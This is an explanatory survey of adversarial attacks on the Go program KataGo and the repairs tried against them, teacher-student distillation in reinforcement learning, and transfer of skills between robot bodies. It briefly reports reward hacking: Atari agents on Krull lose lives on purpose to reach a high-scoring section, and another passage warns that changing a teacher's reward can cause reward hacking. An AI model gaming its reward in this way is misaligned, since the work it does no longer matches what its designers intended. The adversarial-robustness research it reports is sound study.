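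A new attacker, trained the same way against the repaired program, learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond human strength. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

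The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the ring without a computer's help. On a public Go server, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically any opponent.

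Other programs shared the weakness, but the attacker exploited it less reliably against them. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs kept making moves that the attacker's model of KataGo did not predict. Human players adapted better and used the ring to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Self-play is a likely explanation. A player learns that a move was a mistake only if the opponent punishes it. In self-play both sides use the same network, so if one overrates a ring of stones, the other does too and doesn't attack it, and the result of the game doesn't correct the estimate. A program that learns only from itself can keep its blind spots however many games it plays. Looking further ahead helps a little, but the search still uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

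Self-play is probably not the only reason the attack works. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players. One was a convolutional network, the type in AlphaGo Zero, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. In a test based on 24 of the attacker's games, the attack succeeded against this network about 70% of the time, although it had never learned from self-play. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too. The attack succeeded 24% of the time against the other network, which also contained transformer layers that can relate distant points on the board directly.

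Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### Repairs

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, losing all 50 games against a KataGo that ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

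*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three kinds of repair. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included more ring positions. The second was an arms race, with a defender and an attacker trained in turn for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch by self-play. The table shows how often a retrained attacker beat each program.

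| Program under attack | Repair | Attacker's wins | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some training games start from ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from two newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Arms-race defender | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
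| Transformer program | Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the attackers had different amounts of training. The repairs made attacks harder but did not rule them out. Repairs against a known attack took few resources and worked well, but none held against an attacker that could keep learning. When the arms-race defender ran 512 simulations per move, it lost 81% of games to a new attacker that had used less than 5% as much computing power. When it ran 4,096, it lost 4%.

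Most of the new attacks were still rings, with a different size or a different group inside. These variations make little difference to a person, and an experienced player can easily tell a novice how to defend. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. One attack was of a new kind, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or replacing plain self-play with methods that train a population of different players. The players in a population are less likely to all share the same weakness, but training them takes more computing power.

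In July 2026 a person also beat KataGo without an obvious trick. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months, and in the deciding game he played calmly for territory. He said KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it does not take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may explain this too. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, so it rates a gamble that depends on a human mistake as a bad move.

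KataGo is still training on volunteers' computers, which had played more than 106 million training games by November 2026, according to the project's website, KataGo Distributed Training. In August 2026 the project began switching to transformer networks, which are stronger than the old ones. Earlier gains in strength did not by themselves remove the weakness, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to the ring. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so it is still an open question whether the current networks have the same weakness.

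## Neural networks trained by other neural networks, 2013 to 2026

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to reproduce the moves chosen by a search that used the same network. In distillation, a student network learns from a separate teacher network that has already finished training. If the two networks have the same layers, engineers can copy the weights instead. Distillation is useful when the networks have to differ, for instance because the student must fit on a cheaper chip, handle several tasks at once, or run on a robot whose sensors provide less information than the teacher had.

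### Copying a policy into another network

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, worked with DeepMind's Atari networks and ten games. For each game they followed the same procedure:

1. They trained a teacher by deep Q-learning and then froze its weights.
2. The teacher played the game, with 5% of its moves random so that the games varied. A program recorded the screens and the teacher's value estimate for every available action.
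3. A formula turned each set of values into probabilities.
4. Training adjusted the student until its probabilities for the same screens came close to the teacher's.

The student received no reward and made no moves of its own during training. The formula in step 3 is the softmax function:

probability of action a = exp(Q(a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(b) / τ)

The sum runs over all actions b. The temperature τ is a number that people choose, and a low temperature exaggerates the differences between the values. For example, if the teacher values three actions at 1.00, 1.02 and 0.97, the probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.32, and a student that copied them would act almost at random. At temperature 0.01 they are about 0.12, 0.88 and 0.01, which makes the teacher's preference clear.

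The loss in step 4 measures how far the student's probabilities s(a) are from the teacher's probabilities p(a):

loss = Σ p(a) × log( p(a) / s(a) )

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the sharpened targets. An untrained student that gives each of the three actions a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 0.70. Once training has moved its probabilities to 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, the loss is 0.12.

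Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who introduced the term distillation, had recommended a high temperature for classifiers. A classifier is usually almost certain of one answer, and a high temperature brings out what it has learned about the others. But an Atari network's values for different actions lie close together, because it makes 15 decisions a second and a single one rarely matters much. Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures and kept 0.01, which magnifies the differences between the values.

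A student trained to match the raw values instead reached 34% of the teacher's score on the game Breakout, against 95% with the sharpened probabilities. The example suggests a reason, since a student that estimates the three values as 1.02, 1.00 and 0.97 is off by very little but picks the wrong action.

Students could be much smaller than their teachers. With 25% of the teacher's weights they averaged 108% of its score over the ten games, with 7% they averaged 102%, and with 4% they averaged 84%. Results varied widely between games, and the smallest student achieved 137% of its teacher's score on Seaquest but 21% on Space Invaders. Small networks that learn the games directly by Q-learning do considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues think this is because a Q-learning network must represent a series of policies on the way to its final one, while a student needs to represent only the final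 one.

One student network also learned all ten games from ten teacher networks. It had four times as many weights as a single teacher and averaged 89% of the teachers' scores. A network trained on the ten games together by Q-learning did no better than chance on most of them.

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) developed a similar method, *Actor-Mimic*, at the University of Toronto. Their loss, −Σ p(a) × log s(a), differs from the loss above only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so it changes the student's weights in the same way. It has the same form as the second term in AlphaGo Zero's loss.

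The main difference is that the student plays while it learns, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for whatever screens the student reaches. A student that trains only on the teacher's games never sees the results of its own mistakes. One wrong move can take it to a screen it has no example for, where it is likely to make another mistake. In the analysis by Parisotto and colleagues, the loss from such errors grows with the square of the game's length if only the teacher plays during training, and in proportion to the length if the student plays.

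Their student network learned eight games and was the size of one teacher. Its performance levelled off after about 5 million frames per game, while the teachers had trained for up to 50 million. Parisotto and colleagues describe the student as close to expert on seven of the eight games, which is generous, because its average score was 59% of the teacher's on Crazy Climber and 68% on Space Invaders. On Seaquest, which the teacher itself played badly, the student averaged 28% of the teacher's score.

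In both projects people chose the games, the networks and the temperature, and told the student which game it was playing. The teachers had learned from the game score, so the goal also came from people, indirectly. The student's training data contained only screens and probabilities, with no statement of the goal. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies the low-temperature loss to policies that help run mobile phone networks, again to make them smaller. Developers also distil language models, and a student can pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on, as later sections describe.

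### A limited number of hints

Distillation needs the teacher's output for every screen. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied a teacher that can suggest an action only a fixed number of times while the student learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher and student need to share only a list of actions. Unlike Bashful's records, these suggestions also work for a student with different inputs, and the student's learning rule can differ from the teacher's.

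The learners were not neural networks. Their value estimates were weighted sums of measures, such as distances to food and ghosts in Pac-Man. Torrey and Taylor compared four ways to spend the hints:

- Early advising uses them up in the first situations the student meets.
- Importance advising saves them for situations where the choice matters. The importance of a situation is the teacher's highest action value minus its lowest. A junction where one turn is worth 900 points and the other 500 has an importance of 400.
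- Mistake correcting requires the student to announce each move in advance. The teacher spends a hint only if the situation is important and the move is wrong.
- Predictive advising does the same without announcements, by predicting the student's next move from its earlier ones.

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 hints, about half as many as the moves in one well-played game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. Mistake correcting generally sped up learning the most. Predictive advising sometimes matched it, but did slightly worse than importance advising when only 61% of its predictions were right. Early advising greatly helped students with a simple set of measures but made no significant difference to those with a better set. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, 100 hints also sped up learning, though the strategies differed less.

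Weak teachers could help stronger students. Teachers that averaged about 2,600 points sped up the learning of students able to reach 3,800, provided the teachers used their hints on the students' mistakes. The students then overtook their teachers. They could do so because a hint only leads the student to try an action, and the student's own rewards still determine what it learns from the attempt.

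Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas continued the Pac-Man work in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) and found that the quality of advice depends on how much a teacher's scores vary as well as on their average.

People had done much to make the hints effective. Torrey and Taylor designed the measures and started the students with low value estimates, because students with high estimates keep trying unexplored actions before repeating the advised ones. They also tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher-student pair and reported the best. The results therefore show what well-timed hints can achieve, and a teacher that had to find the right threshold itself would probably do worse.

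### Teachers whose influence fades

A student that only copies has little reason to become better than its teacher. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combined copying with ordinary reinforcement learning:

loss = the student's own reinforcement-learning loss + λ × the gap between its action probabilities and the teacher's

The weight λ sets how strongly the teacher influences the student. It starts high, when the student is untrained and rarely receives rewards, and later falls towards zero.

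Schmitt and colleagues used a teacher network to help train a student network on 30 tasks in three-dimensional game worlds, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. A score of 100 would mean human level on every task. The teacher was a small network that had reached 39.7 after 10 billion frames. A larger student, trained with a teacher whose influence faded over time, reached 56.9 after the same amount of practice. The same large network reached 51.9 without a teacher, so most of the student's lead over its teacher came from its size. The teacher mainly reduced the practice needed early on. The student needed about a seventh as much practice as the network without a teacher to reach a score of 30, but about two thirds as much to reach 50. These figures leave out the teacher's 10 billion frames.

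Reducing λ over time was essential, because with a constant λ the student stalled at about 41, close to its teacher's score. Schmitt and colleagues tried six schedules that reduced λ steadily to zero. Final scores ranged from 50.3 to 60.8, and the lowest was slightly worse than training without a teacher. In the main experiment, a program set λ by training a group of students in parallel. It periodically compared each student with another, replaced it with a copy of the other if that one was clearly better, and made small random changes to its settings. This spared people from choosing λ by trial and error, though they still wrote the rewards for all 30 tasks.

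Several specialist teachers helped far more than a single generalist. A student with a separate expert for each task scored 73.8. In the laser-tag task with one opponent, rewards were so rare that even the specialist had learned nothing. The student still mastered the task because the skill of another expert, trained against three opponents, carried over. The program cut the useless expert's weight to zero.

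### A teacher with more information than the student

Robots often learn in simulation, where the software contains facts that no real sensor measures reliably, such as how slippery the ground is. A teacher network in the simulator can use these facts to learn quickly. A student network then learns to produce the same actions using only the data that a real robot's sensors provide.

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues used this method for ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning and received the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any outside push. The student had no camera and received only measurements of the robot's own body, mainly its joint positions, movement and tilt.

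A single reading from the joints says little about the ground, but a series of readings says more. A foot that stops early has hit something, and a foot that keeps sliding is on a slippery surface. The student therefore received the last two seconds of readings, and training minimised two gaps at once:

loss = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's summary − student's summary)²

The teacher's first layers compress the hidden facts into the summary, a list of numbers. The second term trains the student to estimate those numbers from its readings. As in Actor-Mimic, the student controlled the robot during training and the teacher supplied the correct output for each situation. When Lee and colleagues trained a similar network without a teacher, it could not get the robot up a slope or over a step.

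After training in the simulator, the student controlled the real robots with no further training. In a forest, the robot never fell under its control, while the team's previous conventional controller often failed on loose branches, thick vegetation and mud. On moss, the robot walked at 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 under the old controller. Two robots also used the student in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search underground spaces, and completed four 60-minute missions without a fall. In a laboratory test with a 10-kilogram load, which the training had never included, the robot could climb steps up to 13.4 centimetres high, while the old controller could not manage any step.

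The simulator had contained only rigid ground, with no mud, snow or plants. When a foot caught on a step, the robot also lifted it higher on the next stride, a reflex that nobody had programmed.

People still designed much of the skill. Lee and colleagues wrote the reward for moving in the commanded direction and a generator that gave each leg a basic stepping motion, which the network then corrected. They took the rhythm from an older controller, and the robot could only trot. They also defined the hills, steps and stairs, though a program chose their difficulty. The robot could not see, so it would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

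### When the student cannot copy the teacher

ANYmal can detect a slippery floor after a step or two, but copying the teacher fails when the teacher relies on facts that leave no trace in the student's readings. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), which trains a robot to retrieve objects from clutter, describes how two situations can look identical to the student while the teacher can tell them apart and acts differently in each. One remedy is to give the student more information, in this case a memory of earlier observations and a plan that a simulator computed from the initial scene.

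Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, built a very simple case of the problem. An agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and must reach a target corner, one of the four. The teacher is told which corner is the target and goes straight there. The student is not told, so its best strategy is to visit the corners in turn, which it can do within the 60 moves allowed. The teacher never needs to search, so it never demonstrates searching. A student that copied it succeeded 24% of the time, about the rate expected from picking a corner at random and stopping there.

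RAIL changes the teacher so that it learns only behaviour that the student can reproduce:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator, and a program records what the teacher and the student would each observe at the same moment.
2. Two networks, one for each side, turn these observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists from the same moment similar and lists from different moments dissimilar. Facts that only one side can observe do not help with this matching, so they tend to drop out.
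3. A single policy learns by reinforcement learning from the teacher's list. The rewards do not change the two networks.
4. After training, the student uses the same policy with its own list.

The restriction in step 3 prevents the teacher's private facts from returning. When Mammadov and colleagues removed it, the student's success in the corner task fell from 100% to 28%. They also found that another network could determine the agent's position from the teacher's list every time, but identified the target corner correctly only 25.4% of the time, no better than chance.

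The table shows how often students succeeded at this task and two others. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the squares in front of it and has to turn to look around, while the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares. In CollectHealth, the student has to collect the right kind of object.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 24% | 12% | 28% |
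| Copying while the student acts | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Penalising the teacher for moves that are hard to copy | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The last row shows that the first two tasks did not need a teacher, and that a badly matched teacher made students much worse. RAIL beat learning alone only in CollectHealth and in a simulated running task, where it scored 2,510 against 1,824. Mammadov and colleagues picked the tasks to expose the problem and tested only in simulation, so the method still needs testing on a real robot.

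Penalising the teacher also lowered its success rate to 93–95%. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), which also aligns what the teacher and student observe, warns that changing the teacher's reward can stop it from learning the task or lead to reward hacking. RAIL leaves the reward as people wrote it, but needs paired observations from the same moments, which a simulator provides easily.

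### When experience from another task helps or harms

A network trained on one task can also be a starting point for learning another. Parisotto and colleagues took a student that had learned 13 Atari games from teachers and trained it on seven new games by ordinary Q-learning. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) tested transfer between single Atari games. The scores below can only be compared within a row, because games and training times differ between rows.

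| Earlier training | New game | Score from scratch | Score with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 games | Breakout, after 3 million frames | 29 | 216 |
| 13 games | Video Pinball, after 10 million frames | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| 13 games | Robotank, after 10 million frames | 34 | 23 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.8 | 5.9 |

Similarity explains part of this. The 13 games included Pong, which, like Breakout and Video Pinball, requires the player to keep a ball in play. Robotank, where the player aims a tank's gun in three dimensions, resembled none of them. But similarity does not explain why Space Invaders halved the score in Pong and slightly raised it in Breakout, though both games use a ball and a paddle.

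Earlier training also made little difference in the game Krull, for an unrelated reason. Every network that Parisotto and colleagues trained on it, whatever its starting point, learned a form of reward hacking: losing a life on purpose to reach a section where random jumping earned a lot of points.

Too much earlier training can also do harm. In the 2026 Atari experiments, networks that had trained on the first game for 200 million steps instead of 10 million gained nothing on the second or did worse than a fresh network. The suspected cause is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn.

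*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern in robotics. A critic, a network that estimates how good an action is, was first trained on 64 tasks. On new tasks it started well ahead of a critic with random weights, but it lost that lead within one round of training and then fell behind. The proposed explanation is again loss of plasticity, and again nobody has confirmed it. Stopping the comparison after the first round would have led to the opposite conclusion about earlier training.

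Small steps between related tasks seem safer. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026), a simulated robot that had first learned to reach and then to push learned sooner how to slide an object. The evidence comes from three runs, and the figures are approximate, read from learning curves. *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that researchers study the reuse of trained networks in separate subfields, which makes it hard to say when reuse is better than training from scratch.

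Some recent methods try to decide automatically when to rely on earlier experience. *FAST* (Capurso, Piccoli and Bacciu, 2025) keeps a library of old driving policies. At regular intervals, a program compares images and a short text description of the new task with those of the old tasks. If the best match exceeds a threshold, the matching policy drives for a while and the student policy learns from the result. Otherwise the student drives. On three simulated driving and racing tasks, this gave results competitive with training from scratch in far fewer steps. People wrote the descriptions, set the threshold and filled the library.

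*Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) tested a similar choice in FrozenLake, a small game about crossing slippery ice. Two of the three sources of experience came from almost the same game. In the third, the chances of where a move would lead could differ by up to 30 percentage points. A method that relied on the most informative source avoided harm from the poor one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, use a teacher from a simpler driving task to keep a student safe while it learns to change lanes on a simulated motorway. The teacher takes over when the student drives too close to other cars, and does so less often as the student's record improves. Training also gives less weight to the teacher's actions if the student would have been unlikely to choose them. The crash rate was 75% lower and the average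 speed 7% higher than with a standard method for learning under safety limits. The teacher decided which action to substitute, but Huang and colleagues wrote the formula for what counts as too close and the rewards for speed, reaching the right lane and avoiding collisions.

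## Passing skills between robots with different bodies, 2016 to 2026

A policy copied from one robot to another works only if the two are nearly identical. A network that has learned to control a seven-joint arm outputs seven numbers at a time, but a six-joint arm can use only six. Even when two arms have the same number of joints, a command that brings a long arm to a cup leaves a shorter one in mid-air.

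Engineers have four ways around this. Robots can exchange records of their attempts, as the Reading robots did, or exchange whole controllers. A robot can also learn from video of another body at work. Most of the recent results come from training one network on data from many bodies at once.

### Swapping controllers

Heinerman, Haasdijk and Eiben (2019), in *Importance of Parameter Settings on the Benefits of Robot-to-Robot Learning*, studied small simulated robots that exchange controllers for collecting pucks and bringing them to a nest. Each robot keeps a set of small neural networks, tests them in turn and counts the pucks each one delivers. It then asks a randomly chosen robot for its best network and replaces its own worst network with the received one if the received one has a higher count. It breeds the next set from the networks that scored well. Sharing sped up learning under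 almost all the settings they tried and left fewer useless controllers in the final sets.

The robots are identical, so a network with 11 sensor inputs and two wheel outputs fits any of them. The receiving robot also relies on a count based on another robot's performance, which would be a mistake if its own motors were weaker.

Even two drones of different makes differ too much for one to simply copy the other's data. The Dynamic Systems Lab's *Efficient Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Learning* collects experiments in which one drone uses another's data to follow a flight path. Converting the data to account for how both drones respond over time cut the transfer error by 60–70% compared with copying the data directly or using a simpler conversion. A drone that learned from a similar partner performed 62% better than one with a badly chosen partner, and the researchers warn that a poor match can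 make a robot unsafe.

### Google's robot arms and their doors

Two of the 2016 projects that Levine and colleagues described had robot arms learn to open doors. Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, used two arms with seven joints each and no demonstrations. Training ran as follows:

1. At the start of each attempt, an arm takes a copy of the current network from a central server.
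2. It acts 20 times a second, with some random noise added to its movements.
3. After every step it sends the server the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation.
4. The server pools the records of both arms and trains the network on them by experience replay, about 100 times a second.

Ordinary Q-learning compares the values of a short list of actions, but a joint can turn at any speed. Gu and colleagues therefore gave the value estimate a fixed shape. For a single joint it is:

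Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ × P(s) × (a − μ(s))²

The network outputs V, P and μ, where P is positive. The estimate is highest when the action a equals μ(s), so the arm can use μ(s) as its best action without searching. If V is 5, P is 2 and μ is 0.3, a speed of 0.3 has an estimated value of 5 and a speed of 0.8 has an estimated value of 4.75.

The two arms learned to pull the door open in about 2.5 hours, and the final policy succeeded in all 20 trials. One arm alone needed well over four hours. As with the Reading robots, the faster learning may only reflect more practice per hour, since the two arms practiced for five hours in total. In a simpler test, reaching a point in space, two or four arms learned much faster than one, but four were little faster than two. A single arm also ended with a worse policy, perhaps because the server kept training on too little fresh data.

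No person showed the arms what to do, but people wrote a reward that rose as the hook came nearer to the handle and as the door turned the right way. Gu and colleagues expected the task to be much harder with a reward only for success. The door also stayed in one place, and the network received the handle's position as an input.

In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) trained four robot arms to open doors in varying positions using camera images. A person first guided each arm by hand through opening its own door. Each arm then improved a simple controller for that door by trial and error, while a shared neural network learned to reproduce what all four controllers did, which is distillation with four teachers. The arms' computers kept the bulky records locally and sent only changes to the network's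 weights to the central server.

The test used a door with a handle that was not used in training. In 50 trials per arm, all four arms opened it in most positions. When the researchers moved one arm's camera by four or five centimetres, that arm still succeeded about half the time. A policy trained with one arm on one door failed with the new door and with the moved camera. This comparison does not separate the effect of having partners from the effect of practising on more doors. One arm that practised on several doors might have done much better, though it would have taken longer.

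Both projects avoided the problem of different bodies. Yahya and colleagues state that their method assumes similar or identical robots, and they suggest splitting a policy into a part that all robots share and a part specific to each body.

### One network, many bodies

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded attempts on 22 kinds of robot, and trained networks, each on combined data from nine robot arms. The networks take in camera images and a written instruction and produce robot commands, so researchers call them vision-language-action models.

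To make the data compatible, O'Neill and colleagues reduced every robot's command to seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper opens. The commands leave out the joints because each robot's own software works out how to move them. But each laboratory's definition of the numbers stayed the same. The same value could be a position for one robot, a shift from the current position for another and a speed for a third, so the network had to infer which was meant from the rest of its input.

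"Open X-Embodiment" (2023) reports tests of a Google robot on skills that appeared only in data from another arm, the WidowX. A network trained on the Google robot's data alone succeeded 27.3% of the time. Training on data from all nine arms raised this to 75.8%, but leaving out the WidowX data reduced it to 42.8%. Data from the other arms therefore helped, but about two thirds of the gain depended on the WidowX data.

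Network size also mattered. On skills that the Google robot had its own data for, a small network's score fell from 92% to 73% when it trained on data from all the arms, while a much larger network scored 91%. Most of the larger network's knowledge came from images and text on the web, which it had learned from first. A mid-sized version scored 44.4% on the transferred skills with this earlier training and 0% without it. O'Neill and colleagues did not test any robot that was absent from the training data.

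*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, extended the approach to more varied bodies: a two-armed tabletop robot called ALOHA, a pair of Franka industrial arms, and Apollo, a humanoid. Of the 230 tasks in its benchmark, 28 tested whether a robot could do something that people had recorded only on another robot. ALOHA's data came mostly from work on a flat table, for instance, so it was tested on hanging belts and headphones on a wall, which the Franka arms had been recorded doing. Apollo was tested on skills found only in ALOHA's data.

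In the report's charts, networks trained on one robot's data did poorly on these tasks, and the combined network did much better. A training method for aligning the robots' movements helped a lot with ALOHA and the Franka arms but less with the humanoid, whose body differs most. Many charts show progress scores, which are more generous than success rates. A robot that tried to hang a belt and failed still scored 0.9 out of 1. For the transfer tasks, the report therefore also gives success rates, which confirm that the robots finished some of them.

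### Robots in 2026

Newer systems differ mainly in what they treat as common to all bodies. *LAP* (2026) trains the network to express movements in language, which is the same for every robot. *PointPilot* (2026) predicts how an object should move through space, and a separate program works out how a particular robot can produce that motion. According to the overview in *WLA³* (2026), other recent models describe the hand's movement from the camera's point of view or relative to the hand's current position.

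Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, relies on varied training data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) introduced its latest model of this kind, which receives pictures of intermediate goals from a second network while it works. The company also retrained an earlier model, π0.5, without its original collection of data from other kinds of robot, and measured how often it followed an instruction. This test shows how much other robots' data help a robot that already has plenty of its own.

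Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) tests how quickly a small model that runs on the robot itself adapts to a new body, compared with its predecessor. The two test robots, SO101 and Dexmate, were added only in the last stage of training, with varying hours of data for each task.

The table summarizes these results. The figures for π0.7 come from The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

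| System | Test | Without data of its own | With data of its own | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Google robot, skills from another arm | 75.8% | — | 27.3% without other robots' data |
| *LAP* | Three robots absent from training | Over 50% | — | About half that for the best rival |
| π0.7 | Folding T-shirts on a two-armed industrial robot | 80% | — | About the same for skilled people steering that robot for the first time |
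| *PointPilot* | Eight simulated tasks, two new robots | 10.4 and 16.6 points below the original robot | — | X-VLA, a rival model, 11.4 and 64.7 points below |
| π0.5 | Following instructions | — | 86% | 74% without the other robots' data |
| On-Device 2 | SO101 | — | 6.7%, rising to 53.3% with more data | Predecessor rose from 0% to 6.7% |
| On-Device 2 | Dexmate | — | 24.4%, rising to 75.6% with more data | Predecessor rose from 13.3% to 33.3% |

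The rows can't be ranked, since each test used different tasks. The T-shirt result is the most striking, because a person steering an unfamiliar robot faces much the same problem as the network. But it is only one task, and the folding was all that was missing from that robot's data.

PointPilot's advantage depends on how different the robots look. On the robot that resembles the original, it lost almost as many points as X-VLA. X-VLA's score collapsed only on the second robot, which looks quite different. This suggests that networks that turn pictures directly into commands learn partly to recognise a particular arm in the image.

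The SO101 figures show that a good general model may achieve little at first on an unfamiliar body. Its advantage is how quickly it then learns. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, are enough to adapt the model to a new two-armed robot. The improvement over its predecessor cannot all be credited to data from other robots, because the two models also differ in other ways.

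### Learning by watching

Video contains no motor commands, but it is easy to collect and can be used whichever body appears in it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) trains a network on one type of robot to predict both the next video images and the robot's next actions. The network then trains on 10 to 20 minutes of video of another robot or of people doing new tasks, learning only to predict the images. Afterwards the first robot made more progress on the new tasks, though its success rates were still moderate.

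A simulated experiment in *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) separates the two kinds of learning more clearly. The network was trained with motor commands for 45 tasks but none for five others, such as hitting a block with a hammer. It failed almost completely at some of the five. Adding video of the same type of robot doing them nearly tripled its success rate, and video of a different robot worked almost as well. The network apparently learned from the video what should happen, and had already learned from the other 45 tasks how to make its own arms do it.

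### Who steered the teacher?

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the arms produced all the experience themselves. Levine and colleagues describe a third 2016 project in which arms also did so, pushing objects at random and pooling the records to learn to predict what a push would do. A user could then click on an object and the place where it should go.

Later systems rely much more on people. O'Neill and colleagues trained their networks by imitation, and most of their datasets were recordings of people steering robots, though one came from arms that had practised grasping on their own. With ALOHA, which was designed for this kind of work, a person moves one pair of robot arms and a second pair copies the movement. The π0.5 experiment used about 400 hours of data from the type of robot it was tested on, in addition to data from other robots. *RDT2* (2026) uses no teacher robot. Its training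 data came from people doing tasks with a hand-held gripper, together with images and text. The network then controlled robots it had not been trained on in simple tasks such as picking up an object or wiping a table, although its success rate was not high, according to the paper.

When a Google robot performs a skill recorded on a WidowX arm, the WidowX has often acted more as a recording device than as a teacher. In those cases a person supplied the skill, and the machine converted it into commands for another body. These systems are therefore weaker evidence for the strong claim than the Reading robots are, though they can do far more.

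Training may be starting to rely more on what robots do on their own. According to The Decoder, π0.7 can learn from failed attempts, which are labeled instead of discarded, and it matches earlier specialist models that Physical Intelligence had refined by reinforcement learning. Both methods use the robots' own attempts, but people still choose the tasks and decide what counts as failure.

### Plans transfer better than touch

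Across these experiments, what transfers best between different bodies is knowledge of the task, such as which object to pick up, where to put it and the order of the steps. Movements of the whole hand through space transfer fairly well between arms with simple grippers. The seven-number command suits such arms because they all work in roughly the same way, by moving a gripper to a place, turning it and closing it.

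Five-fingered hands have no such common command. The hand that Gemini Robotics 2 controls on the Apollo 2 humanoid can move in 22 independent ways, and a single number for how far it is open cannot describe its grip on a light bulb. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that one version of the model can run this hand, another type of hand and a two-fingered gripper, but its success rates vary widely. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* cites a Google DeepMind chart that gives rates of 89.6% for precise insertion with the gripper, 40% for a ziplock bag with the five-fingered hand, and 36% for screwing in a bulb.

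These are different tasks, and the robots probably had data of their own, so the figures show how hard such hands are to control rather than how much skill is lost in transfer. But they make transfer to such a hand look even harder. To screw in a bulb, a hand has to keep it aligned while turning it, and neither a video nor a record of a gripper's position shows how hard the fingers should press. Google DeepMind lists robots with many joints among the known limitations of On-Device 2, and the robots it learned to control quickly all had two arms.

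## Machines that set the tasks, the rewards and the learning rule, 2019 to 2026

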